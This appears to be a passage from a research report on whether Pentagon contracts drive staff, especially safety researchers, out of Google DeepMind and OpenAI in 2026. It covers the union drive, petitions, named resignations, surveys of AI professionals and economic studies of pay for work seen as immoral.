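DeepMind's London staff have gone further than signing letters. In early May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at the lab voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize." Both can be true because only union members voted. The union's announcement does not give the number of members, so the 98% is very weak evidence of what the rest of the lab thinks.

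On May 5 the staff asked Google to recognize the Communication Workers Union and a larger union, Unite. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes the union as saying that the staff wanted Israel and the US military to stop using Google AI. They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). A right of refusal would mainly affect retention, since an objector could change projects without leaving Google. It would do less for people who work on Gemini itself, because any customer might use what they build.

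Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a public mediation service. After the talks went badly, the unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles recognition disputes, asking it to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarizes WIRED's report of the filing. A union official complained that management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise," while Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to both opponents and supporters of the union. The ballot had not yet been held on December 1, when Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two supporters for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Estimates of how many staff it would cover range from 1,000 to 1,200.

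Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over military contracts. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind's position is that they can bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. In an earlier drive across Google's UK offices, Unite similarly asked for bargaining on "Pay, Hours & Holidays" (*Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*). A recognized union could still embarrass the company or organize a strike, but it would probably need Google's agreement to negotiate over Google's choice of customers.

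The earlier drive also suggests that not every union supporter objects to defense work. Unite complained then about the mass layoffs of 2023, reorganizations, pay and performance reviews. The two unions had already taken a case about Google UK to the arbitration committee, which published its outcome in November 2025, and Google still had no recognized union there in May 2026. The military contracts are clearly the main grievance at DeepMind, where the organizers mention Israel's use of the technology in Gaza at least as often as the Pentagon, but a yes vote does not show whether the voter objects to defense work.

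Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind's human resources team worries a lot about people leaving, and that the lab has had no layoffs in years. They have an interest in believing this because it strengthens their position. One of them thought staff at American labs cared more about AI's threat to human survival than about contracts with defense departments. If that is right, a union drive in London is a poor guide to how safety researchers in San Francisco would respond to similar contracts.

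### Signatures and departures

The number of signatures rose with each petition after 2024, but the petitions went to different groups and asked for different things. A much smaller share of the people eligible to sign signed the 2026 letter to Pichai than the Maven letter.

| Petition | Open to | Signatures | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | Google staff | About 4,000 | 5% of Google |
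| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | DeepMind staff | Nearly 200 | 5% of DeepMind |
| Petition to Dean, February 2026 | DeepMind and Google research staff | About 250 | At most 6% of DeepMind |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | Google staff | Over 600, later about 1,000 | 0.3%, later 0.5% of Alphabet |

The 2026 shares are rough because they assume that DeepMind still had about 4,000 staff and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had somewhat more than 180,000. DeepMind has probably grown since 2024, and some of the people who signed the petition to Dean worked elsewhere in Google, so the true share for that petition is probably lower. The letter to Pichai may have had much more support inside DeepMind than its overall share suggests. If all thousand signers had worked there, they would have been a quarter of its staff. No published breakdown shows how many of them did, or how many were safety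 researchers.

Signatures are a poor predictor of departures, mainly because signing is so easy. After Maven, roughly one signer in 300 resigned. The petition to Dean included the line, "We love working at Google and want to be proud of our work." People who write this are trying to improve a company they would like to stay at. So are those who join a union, since a right to refuse projects is useless to someone about to quit.

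People who signed the letter did not necessarily agree with the whole request. Turner signed the April letter despite thinking that a ban on all classified work drew the line in the wrong place, because it seemed better than no line. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Turner resigned in June and that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union drive, left in October. Hundreds of others who signed the letter have not publicly announced that they are leaving.

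Some people may leave over military work without signing anything or saying why. Liguori published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which bars them for life from disparaging the lab. Steinhorn reports that the company is looking to amend the clause for existing contracts. While it remains in force, former employees have a legal reason to keep quiet about Google's military work.

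## Who has resigned over military work, and how many were safety researchers?

At least five people have publicly resigned from OpenAI or Google over military work since the start of 2024, all of them in 2026. Only one, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, was clearly a safety researcher. Andreas Kirsch, also of DeepMind, gave reasons that many safety researchers would share, but journalists have described him only as an AI researcher.

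The table lists people who said under their own names that military work was a main reason they left. It excludes the 28 people Google fired over the 2024 sit-ins because they did not resign.

| Name | Role | Date in 2026 | Main stated reason | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, robotics and hardware manager | March 7 | OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal before it had defined the limits | No employer named; plans to stay in "physical AI" |
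| René Mayrhofer | Google, principal engineer for Android security | Told colleagues May 18, stayed until August 31 | Pacifism | Research on privacy and security |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, research scientist in AI safety | June | No binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance | None; declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team |
| Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind, research scientist | October | Google cannot oversee or veto what the Pentagon does | Unknown |
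| Sofia Liguori | Google DeepMind, research engineer in a sustainability team | October 20 | Google's work for the US and Israeli militaries | Unknown |

This list is probably incomplete. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke in October to several tech workers who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to, but the extracts name only Kirsch and Liguori. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also reported in early August that "multiple employees" had publicly said they resigned over Google's April contract, though that might mean only Turner and Mayrhofer.

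The number was probably still small in the summer. Turner had spent months organizing against the contract and knew many of its opponents, but in July he wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that he knew of only one other person who had left over it, Mayrhofer.

### A rushed agreement at OpenAI

Kalinowski resigned eight days after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon. Some early reports overstated her seniority, and AFP corrected its story to call her a manager (*OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal*, AFP, 2026). Her job was to build up the company's robotics organization, including hiring for it, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), a reprint of an NPR report.

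She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, and she did not object to military work as such. She complained that OpenAI announced the deal before it had properly defined the guardrails. In her view, spying on Americans without a court's oversight and letting AI kill without a person's approval were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got." She also praised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said her concern was more about the process than particular people.

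OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear: no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons. Kalinowski and the company named much the same limits, but disagreed about whether OpenAI had worked them out before it signed. After criticism of the deal, Altman said that OpenAI would modify the contract to rule out "domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals," AFP reported. This supports Kalinowski's view, since OpenAI would not have needed to change the contract if it had settled the wording beforehand.

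Of the five, Kalinowski seems to have been the easiest to keep. A few more weeks of discussion and firmer wording might have been enough, and OpenAI could have offered both without giving up the Pentagon as a customer. But she was not a safety researcher, and none of the people named in these cases were on OpenAI's safety staff.

### Limits and oversight at Google DeepMind

Turner is the most important case for the claim that defense work drives safety researchers away. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls him an AI safety researcher, and he describes his work the same way.

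Turner's dispute with Google began over immigration enforcement. In January 2026 federal immigration officers killed two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the same department. He wanted Google to end those sales, and he later widened his campaign to try to prevent the Pentagon deal.

Turner is not a pacifist either. The contract terms he drafted for Google would have allowed uses such as missile defense but ruled out both autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people the government had no particular reason to investigate. Google instead signed a contract with no binding limits on either, and Turner concluded that he could not stay in good conscience. His main reasons were ethical. He also worried about the safety of unmonitored models on classified networks, but he discusses this in an appendix of anticipated questions in his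 essay.

Turner had been thinking about leaving since February, when he realized that Google would probably sign the contract. He also thought he might do better safety work elsewhere. He guesses that he would have stayed "a few more months" if Google had not signed, so the signing seems to have made him leave sooner, but it may not be why he left. Still, the prospect of the deal first made him consider leaving, so it's hard to say whether he would still be at DeepMind if the Pentagon had never asked for one.

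Turner left without another job and was unemployed in July. He did not approach competing labs, and he declined outreach from OpenAI's safety team. He points out that people who leave a top lab usually join another one and collect a large bonus. Giving that up makes his stated reasons more credible. At least at first, no other frontier lab gained the safety researcher DeepMind lost. Turner doesn't explain why he turned OpenAI down, but he mentions analysts who found wide loopholes in OpenAI's own Pentagon contract.

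Turner's essay gives one side of a dispute. He warns that readers cannot verify his accounts of private conversations and should weight those passages accordingly. This matters more for his criticism of Google's executives than for his own reasons and plans, which he is in a good position to know.

Kirsch publicly criticized the contract months before he left, saying he was "ashamed" of it, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). When he resigned in October, he told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon uses its AI and little ability to monitor that use. He thought the company's governance was too weak for military and classified work, and too weak "to develop artificial superintelligence safely in the future."

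The remark about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, reflects a standard concern in AI safety. A company that accepts a contract under which it cannot see what its current models are doing may be no better at controlling much stronger ones. A better Pentagon contract might not have kept Kirsch, because he doubted Google's governance as a whole.

By job title, the table contains one safety researcher. If the concern is that labs are losing safety-minded people, whatever their jobs, Kirsch probably belongs in the count too. The limits of this broader count are unclear, since Kalinowski also wanted better guardrails and could arguably be included.

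### Objections to war itself

Mayrhofer would have objected to the contract unless it ruled out offensive military use. He is a pacifist who had decided long ago not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare, although he considers strictly defensive action somewhat different. "Proactively harming people is not something that I can or will be involved with," he wrote in his farewell note, quoted by eWeek. He would probably have had the same problem at Anthropic, which was also a military supplier.

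He also accused management of quietly abandoning its climate goals because of the energy that AI models use, and of making such decisions without debate inside the company.

Mayrhofer mentions the canceled military work and the 2018 principles among the things that had made Google attractive. He joined in 2017, before the Maven protest and the weapons pledge, so the pledge can't have been why he joined, but it may have helped keep him there for eight years. This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that the pledge affected retention, although it rests on what one man remembered as he was leaving.

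Mayrhofer used to run security for the Android platform, so he is the kind of expert defense work is supposed to attract. His resignation suggests that people who are good at security are not necessarily comfortable with the military. But one resignation is weak evidence about security staff in general, and protecting phones and their users is different from guarding a lab's models against spies.

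Leaving may also have been easier for him than for most employees. His Google Research profile, *Rene Mayrhofer*, lists an academic role at Johannes Kepler University Linz alongside his work for Android. He planned to continue research on encryption, digital identity and secure communications. More than two months before his last day, he said he would immediately stop any work connected to AI systems that the Pentagon agreement might cover.

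Liguori first objected to Google's work with Israel. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined DeepMind in May 2023. Her project used AI to route electricity more efficiently through the power grid. She learned more about Nimbus while on maternity leave, and when she returned in August 2025 she wrote to her team, asking how they could work on AI for good without even mentioning Nimbus. A senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting.

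The Pentagon contract finally led Liguori to quit. She stopped working the day after the news, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned almost six months later. She told Biddle that she could not keep working for a company that was going to help kill people. Canceling the Pentagon contract would probably not have kept her for long, because Google would still have had Nimbus.

Biddle contrasts Liguori with researchers who quit because they fear that AI might someday turn against humanity. The contrast is mostly fair, since she objected to things Google was already doing. But her resignation letter also called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea." It is hard to separate resignations over military work from those over AI safety, because someone can oppose a military contract and also think the whole industry is moving too fast.

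### Jeff Dean's departure

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would be the most influential person on the list if he had left over the contract. He signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons and, in March 2026, the legal brief backing Anthropic. On August 5, Google announced that he was leaving to start a company with several colleagues (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Axios, 2026).

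Some observers suspected that the Pentagon contract was part of the reason Dean left. Turner had argued in July that nobody who signed the 2018 pledge could honestly stay at Google without explaining themselves. In August he updated his essay to praise Dean for leaving and honoring the pledge, but he also wrote that no public information tied the departure to the contract.

There are more ordinary explanations. Dean's startup plans to automate scientific and engineering experiments, which is an attractive project in its own right. DeepMind was also struggling. Axios reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several top researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had already left for competing labs. An August article in Fortune attributed the lab's troubles to stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout.

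Google is also investing in Dean's company. This makes a moral motive somewhat less likely, because people who resign in protest do not usually take their old employer's money. It also gives Dean a good reason not to mention such a motive if he had one. He was not primarily a safety researcher, so including him would make the list of objectors more impressive without adding to the number of safety researchers, which matters most here.

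### Safety researchers who left for other reasons

OpenAI lost far more safety researchers in 2024 than have publicly left any lab over military work. The former researcher Goldman cited said nearly half of one safety group had left. Even if that group had started with only 20 people, that would be more people than the table lists, and most of those listed were not safety researchers.

OpenAI relaxed its ban on military uses in 2024, so the dates alone don't rule out a connection between military work and the departures. But Jan Leike, the best-known person to leave, gave a different reason, writing in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to products. He had co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI didn't agree to put its models on classified networks until almost two years later.

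In 2026 more researchers quit over the risk of catastrophe. Biddle describes "a wave" of them but gives no number. The researcher who left Anthropic in September was one. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, had already resigned in February, about two weeks before the Pentagon's ultimatum. His farewell letter, which Gizmodo found exasperatingly vague, lists projects such as defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and a study of how AI assistants could make people less human. He doesn't blame military work in it, but the letter is also too vague to confidently count his departure as a resignation over catastrophic risk.

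These comparisons are not quite fair to critics of defense work. The 2024 estimate for OpenAI includes everyone who left the group, even people who never said why, while the table includes only people who resigned publicly and gave a military reason. A fair comparison would include all the safety researchers who left over military contracts, whether or not they said so, but nobody outside the labs knows that number.

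Ordinary turnover would hide a small effect. If DeepMind has 100 safety staff and normally loses a tenth of them each year, about five would have left anyway in the six months after Google signed, and the departures of Turner and Kirsch would be hard to distinguish from the usual ones.

By the end of the summer, safety staff at DeepMind also had a grievance about a reorganization. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of the lab and into its global affairs division. Critics feared that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Global affairs is run by Kent Walker, who had defended the Pentagon contract to employees. If a member of that team quit in the autumn, the reason might have been the reorganization, the contract or both.

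I think broken promises could explain the overlap between departures over military work and other safety departures. A researcher might not care about the weapons pledge itself, but conclude from its removal that Google would also drop its safety rules when they became expensive. Turner makes a similar argument about senior staff who signed the 2018 pledge and stayed, writing that their next commitment "is worth less." If this is common, defense work could push out safety researchers who have no objection to the military, and they would say they left because they no longer trusted the company.

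### What the list misses

Some people have probably resigned over military work without saying so publicly. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that "a lot of people" who felt strongly about the lab's changed ethical position had gone. The employee gave no number, and some of those people may have left for other reasons, such as their pay or their manager. I think this is decent evidence that the true total is higher than five, but almost no evidence of how much higher.

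Google's employment contract includes a lifetime ban on disparaging the company, which gave people a reason to keep quiet. Liguori said she had always been prepared for Google to fire her for her activism, but that the risk of a lawsuit "is different." She spoke anyway, partly because she thinks talking about facts is not the same as criticizing. Dozens of staff discussed the ban in a special group, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to a Washington Post report summarized in InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026).

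Google partly backed down in early November. Breese reported that an executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Google also said it would ease the terms for new hires. The promise about former staff does not protect people who speak out while they still work there, but it does provide a rough test of whether fear of a lawsuit was the main thing keeping former employees quiet. If it was, more of them should start explaining why they left. If hardly anyone does over the next year, either few of them had objections they were keeping to themselves, or they had other reasons to stay quiet, such as wanting a job at another lab.

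The public cases also probably make moral objections look like a more common reason for leaving than they are, even though the list undercounts objectors. A resignation on principle makes a good news story, and the person leaving often wants colleagues to hear about it. Few people publish an essay about leaving for a bigger salary.

A count made only seven months after Google signed its contract will also miss people who are still deciding whether to resign. Kirsch and Liguori resigned more than five months after the signing. People have notice periods to serve, projects to finish and families to support, and some first try to change the company's decision. Others may have learned of the contract late, since Google never announced it internally.

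Employees can also stop doing some or all of their work before they leave. Liguori did no work for Google for almost six months before she resigned. Turner found that he could not do any more work once Google had signed, and Mayrhofer withdrew from AI projects that the military might use. A safety researcher who stops caring but stays would not appear in any count of departures, and might harm a lab more than one who leaves and is replaced.

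Hiring replacements for people who leave can hide a selection effect. Another DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who had joined for the original mission could leave, but that "a pipeline" of people starting their careers could fill their positions. DeepMind would then have as many staff as before, but fewer who remembered the weapons pledge or had joined because of it.

People who never apply are the hardest to count. Suppose 400 people would normally apply for 40 safety jobs at a lab each year, and a Pentagon contract deters a tenth of them. The lab still has 360 applicants and fills every job. If the people who stayed away were typical applicants, it has lost very little. But if they included ten people it would have hired, the lab would fill a quarter of that year's safety jobs with people it would not otherwise have chosen, and a count of resignations would not show the change.

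## How strongly do moral objections affect who takes or leaves a job?

Surveys can reach people whom a count of resignations misses, such as employees who object to military work but stay. Between 2019 and 2021, three research teams surveyed AI researchers and software engineers about working for the military. Most respondents accepted much military work but opposed autonomous weapons. In one survey, nearly a third of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer worked on such weapons. Far fewer people have publicly resigned since then.

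### Three surveys of AI professionals

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed people with AI skills at companies in six American metropolitan areas for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their title, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, quotes two respondents' reasons for and against Pentagon work. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers software engineers at three large Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defense contractors, and graduates of top computer science departments.

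| Survey | Dates | Responses | Response rate | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September to October 2019 | 524 | 17% | 58% strongly oppose research on autonomous weapons |
| Aiken and colleagues | March to May 2020 | 160 | 4% | 38% positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative about Pentagon-funded AI work |
| RAND | December 2020 to April 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% | 71% uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised |

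The response rates are low, so the results could be badly off if people with strong opinions were unusually likely or unlikely to answer. Aiken and colleagues tested this by leaving defense and security out of some invitations, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the people who answered were typical. In a later comparison with RAND's survey, CSET gives 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%, but the original 4% is probably right, since it matches the roughly 4,000 emails that Aiken and colleagues say they sent.

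RAND's survey calls for more caution. RAND must have contacted about 100,000 people, and only 1.1% responded, so even a slight tendency for one side to reply more often could change the results a lot. Two Pentagon offices paid for the study, according to the Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. Ryseff writes in *Study Recruitment Plan* that protests by technology workers had directly affected the department. If the engineers knew who was paying, those who disliked the Pentagon may have ignored the survey, leaving respondents who were friendlier to military work than their colleagues.

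### Objections depend on the use

Zhang and colleagues asked each respondent about two kinds of research, chosen at random from three: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and software for managing military supplies. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on autonomous weapons, only 20% felt that way about surveillance and 6% about supplies. On average, respondents slightly supported work on supplies.

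Judging by other percentages in the paper, about three quarters of respondents were at least somewhat opposed to research on autonomous weapons. RAND found a similar share, 71%, even though it asked a different question and some of its respondents worked for defense contractors. This agreement makes strong opposition to autonomous weapons the most credible finding in the surveys.

Fewer people objected to lethal uses in general. About a third of RAND's respondents at the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with them, according to i-HLS's *AI for Military Uses*. Edwards's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* (2022) reports that nearly 90% of all RAND's respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from foreign aggression. Pacifists like René Mayrhofer, who left Google over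 the 2026 contract, are therefore probably a small minority.

In an experiment to test the effect of a project's purpose, Aiken and colleagues gave each respondent one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract that the respondent's employer might bid for. 86% were willing to work on predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief in the United States, but only 42% were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. Just 19 people saw the headset contract, so the 42% is eight people. But the difference between humanitarian and battlefield contracts was still statistically significant when the researchers included a second version of each, in which the United States worked with its allies.

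The same respondents gave their own reasons for and against Pentagon work. The most common reason to refuse, which 59% gave, was harm, such as killing people or enabling mass surveillance. Others disliked the bureaucracy and limits on publishing. Just over 40% said a stronger Pentagon commitment to safety and security would make them more willing to take part. Better contract terms might therefore win over some objectors, as they might have won over Caitlin Kalinowski at OpenAI.

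*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found little research beyond anecdotal case studies on whether ethical concerns keep AI companies away from the Pentagon. It cites the CSET survey as evidence that AI professionals are "largely undeterred." That fits their general attitude, since only 24% of respondents felt negative about Pentagon-funded work, but it is too optimistic about battlefield projects. Most of the small group shown the American headset contract were not willing to work on it.

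AI researchers also seem to trust the military less than the public does. Zhang and colleagues asked how much respondents trusted various organizations to shape AI in the public's interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a similar survey. Of all the researchers surveyed, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract and 9% opposed it.

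These results are harder to apply to frontier labs because most of the questions were about single-purpose projects. Under "all lawful use" terms, a lab provides the same model for managing supplies and for choosing targets. A researcher who is happy to help with the first but refuses to help with the second can't work on the model without contributing to both.

Avoiding military projects, the usual way of objecting, is also less useful at these labs. Among respondents who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% told Zhang and colleagues that they would avoid the project, and this was also the most common reaction to battlefield contracts in the CSET survey. But someone who tests Gemini for deception is improving a product that the Pentagon uses, whichever team they are on. Some people will put up with this. Others may resign, even though they would have been content to change projects in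 2019.

A newer questionnaire separates objections to a project from objections to an employer. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, gives students four possible answers about military work. They can say that it doesn't concern them, or that they would not apply to any company that supplies the military. They can also say that they would apply to such a company but avoid teams that work directly on military contracts, or teams that might contribute indirectly. A lab that sells its main model to the Pentagon could lose many of the students who would avoid indirect work, because most of its technical jobs involve that model.

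None of the three older surveys gives separate results for safety researchers. Zhang and colleagues came closest by asking respondents how familiar they were with AI safety. 15% said they were very familiar, and the questionnaire gave having worked on the topic as an example of this. That is about 80 people, about 50 of whom would have seen the question about autonomous weapons. Their answers would be the most relevant evidence in the three surveys, but the paper breaks down opinions on military research only by where people studied and whether they worked in universities or industry.

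### Stated intentions and actual resignations

Zhang and colleagues asked everyone who opposed research on autonomous weapons what they would do if their organization decided to do it, and let them choose several actions. Among opponents, 42% chose "Resign or threaten to resign from your job", which was 31% of all respondents who saw the question. A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out publicly. Fewer than 1% of opponents said they would do nothing.

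Google DeepMind is the best place to compare the survey's 31% with what people do, because its approximate size is known and several of its staff have resigned over military work. If it has about 4,000 employees, 31% would be 1,240 people. Only three have publicly resigned over military work: Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori. That is fewer than one in a thousand, though survey answers and public resignations measure different things.

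The survey figure includes people who would only threaten to resign. A threat made in private leaves no public record, whether or not it works. Turner says that several senior Google employees were ready to take a firm stand if Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, confronted Sundar Pichai over the Pentagon deal. Those employees could honestly have answered that they would resign or threaten to, but a count of resignations would miss any who stayed.

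The situations also differ in that respondents imagined an employer that had decided to research autonomous weapons, while Google sold the Pentagon a general-purpose model. The contract's statement of intent about autonomous weapons may be unenforceable, but it lets employees tell themselves that Google isn't building such weapons.

People seem much less inclined to resign over milder projects. Aiken and colleagues used the same list of actions, added two supportive ones, and asked everyone, not only opponents. Across the five contracts in their survey, 36% of respondents would have expressed interest in joining the project, 24% would have done nothing and 20% would have avoided it. Resigning or threatening to resign was among the three least popular choices. Google's contract probably falls between these projects and the one Zhang and colleagues described.

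Another problem is that 80% of the respondents to the 2019 survey worked in universities, some of them alongside a job in industry, and a third were PhD students. A university is unlikely to decide as a whole to develop autonomous weapons, so many respondents were imagining a situation they would probably never face. DeepMind's 4,000 employees include people who don't do research. If only a quarter are researchers, three resignations would be 0.3% of them, still about a hundredth of the survey figure.

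Nonresponse can explain only part of the gap. Even if nobody who ignored the survey would resign or threaten to, the 31% would fall to about 5% of the people Zhang and colleagues contacted, which is still roughly 70 times the share of DeepMind's staff who have publicly resigned.

In autumn 2019, Google had recently given up Maven, so threatening to resign might have looked like a good way to change a company's decision, but by 2026 staff were probably in a weaker position. The DeepMind count also leaves out quiet resignations and people who have yet to leave.

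Even so, people probably overestimate how readily they would quit. Saying so in a survey is easy, but people who resign can lose their salary, unvested shares, colleagues and sometimes a visa. The Maven protest is much closer to the survey in time, and only about a dozen of Google's roughly 80,000 employees resigned over it. The 31% is better read as a measure of how strongly researchers objected to autonomous weapons than as a forecast of how many would leave.

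Dean, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg all signed a 2018 pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, but they were still at Google when Turner wrote *Why I Left Google DeepMind* in July 2026, despite the Pentagon contract. A signed pledge should be a better guide to what people will do than an anonymous survey, because people who break it risk embarrassment. Turner puts the total number of signers at 5,218, and DeepMind, which Hassabis and Legg cofounded, also signed as an organization.

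The pledge did not say that anyone would resign, though. A signer could also argue that selling a model without prohibiting autonomous weapons is different from supporting them. Turner rejects this defense because Google knew that the Pentagon wanted such weapons and gave up its power to restrict how the model is used. Turner's argument is persuasive, but the signers never agreed on what would break the pledge, so even a sincere promise may not predict a resignation.

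### Extra pay for work that people think is wrong

Turner expected that Google could use retention bonuses to divide employees who threatened to leave together. More generally, an employer may have to pay more to people who find its work offensive. Economists have studied this extra pay mostly outside the technology industry.

*Joining the Dark Side* (Tait, 2022) cites a 1996 study by the economist Robert Frank as early evidence of an "immorality premium." Frank asked graduating Cornell students to choose between pairs of similar jobs. Nearly nine in ten preferred writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society to writing them for Camel cigarettes. The median student among them wanted about $15,000 more a year to switch, a large part of a graduate's salary in the 1990s. The choices were hypothetical, so the students may have exaggerated, just as researchers may have exaggerated how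 readily they would resign.

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) used administrative data, which Tait says are Swiss, to show that actual wages are higher for work people consider immoral. This alone doesn't prove that immorality raises pay, because companies in unpopular industries might be more profitable or need more skilled staff. Schneider and colleagues therefore also ran laboratory experiments, and found that immoral work led to higher wages there too.

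Their results on who takes immoral work are more relevant to AI labs. In the laboratory, people more willing to act immorally were more likely to end up in immoral work. Outside it, they were less put off by companies and industries with a bad moral reputation. In the study's entry in a registry of economic experiments, Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) point out that this could be bad for society when the jobs can cause harm. Higher pay doesn't solve the problem, because it brings in people with mild objections while those who object most strongly stay away.

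The surveys of AI professionals show some signs of similar sorting. According to Edwards, almost 20% of RAND's respondents at defense contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% of those in Silicon Valley. In the CSET survey, people who had worked directly on Pentagon-funded projects felt more positive about such work than others did. They may have taken those jobs because they didn't object, or the experience may have changed their minds.

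Another result from the CSET survey suggests that most people weren't choosing employers based on their views of defense work. Aiken and colleagues checked contract records and found that 63% of respondents worked at a company that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. These respondents felt no differently about Pentagon work from respondents at other companies. Many of them may not have known there was a contract to object to, since only 17% of respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects. Moral objections could affect people's choice of employer more in 2026, when the labs' Pentagon deals have been in the news for months.

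*Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the sorting to people's desire not to be involved in immoral work. Someone with this motive might leave a lab even if a replacement would do the same work. Many safety researchers join labs because they hope to make a dangerous technology safer, so they may care more about what would happen if they left. The experiments may therefore overstate how much moral objections affect these researchers.

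A lab can lose objectors without raising salaries. Suppose 100 qualified engineers are looking for work, and 30 of them refuse to help the military. If the lab wants to hire 50, it can fill every job from the other 70 at its usual salary. If it needs 80, it has to persuade ten objectors and will probably need to offer more. Normal salaries at a lab with military contracts are therefore weak evidence that nobody minds the contracts. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so if enough of them object, a lab might have to pay a premium for them sooner than for other staff.

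### Hiring after scandals and boycotts

Job seekers can act on their objections more easily than people who already have a job. In the CSET survey, some of the 72 people who answered a question about their past decisions said that concerns about the Pentagon had affected where they worked. Their answers are closer to evidence of behavior than answers about a hypothetical contract, though they depend on people's memories and their account of their own motives.

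Facebook had trouble recruiting after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when newspapers revealed that a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Former recruiters told CNBC in May 2019 that about 85% of new graduates from top universities had accepted Facebook's job offers in the 2017–18 school year. By December 2018, they said, the rate had fallen to between 35% and 55%. Facebook said the numbers were wrong.

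If the recruiters were even roughly right, the scandal affected new recruits far more than military contracts seem to have affected employees at the AI labs. That makes sense, because a graduate with several good offers gives up little by declining one. But Facebook's share price also fell sharply in the second half of 2018, which may have made its offers less attractive for purely financial reasons. Facebook's workforce still grew by about a third in the year to March 2019, so the scandal may have changed who joined without leaving the company short of staff.

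A boycott by physicists is closer to the AI case because it concerned military research. In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile-defense program. By May 1986, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the 20 leading US physics departments. That is a much larger share than the share of Google's staff who signed the Maven letter.

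The program's officials said it still received far more research proposals than it could fund, so the boycott probably did more to change who worked on missile defense than to reduce the amount of research. Signers also gave up less than they would have by resigning, because a professor could turn down one source of money and keep their job, laboratory and other grants. A safety researcher at a frontier lab can't do the same unless the lab lets staff refuse military work and has enough other work for them.

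### How unequal departures change a lab

A simple formula shows how much departures change the make-up of a lab. Let *s* be the share of staff who are safety researchers, *a* the fraction of safety researchers who leave, and *b* the fraction of everyone else who leaves. If the lab hires nobody, the new share of safety researchers is:

*s* × (1 − *a*) ÷ [*s* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*)]

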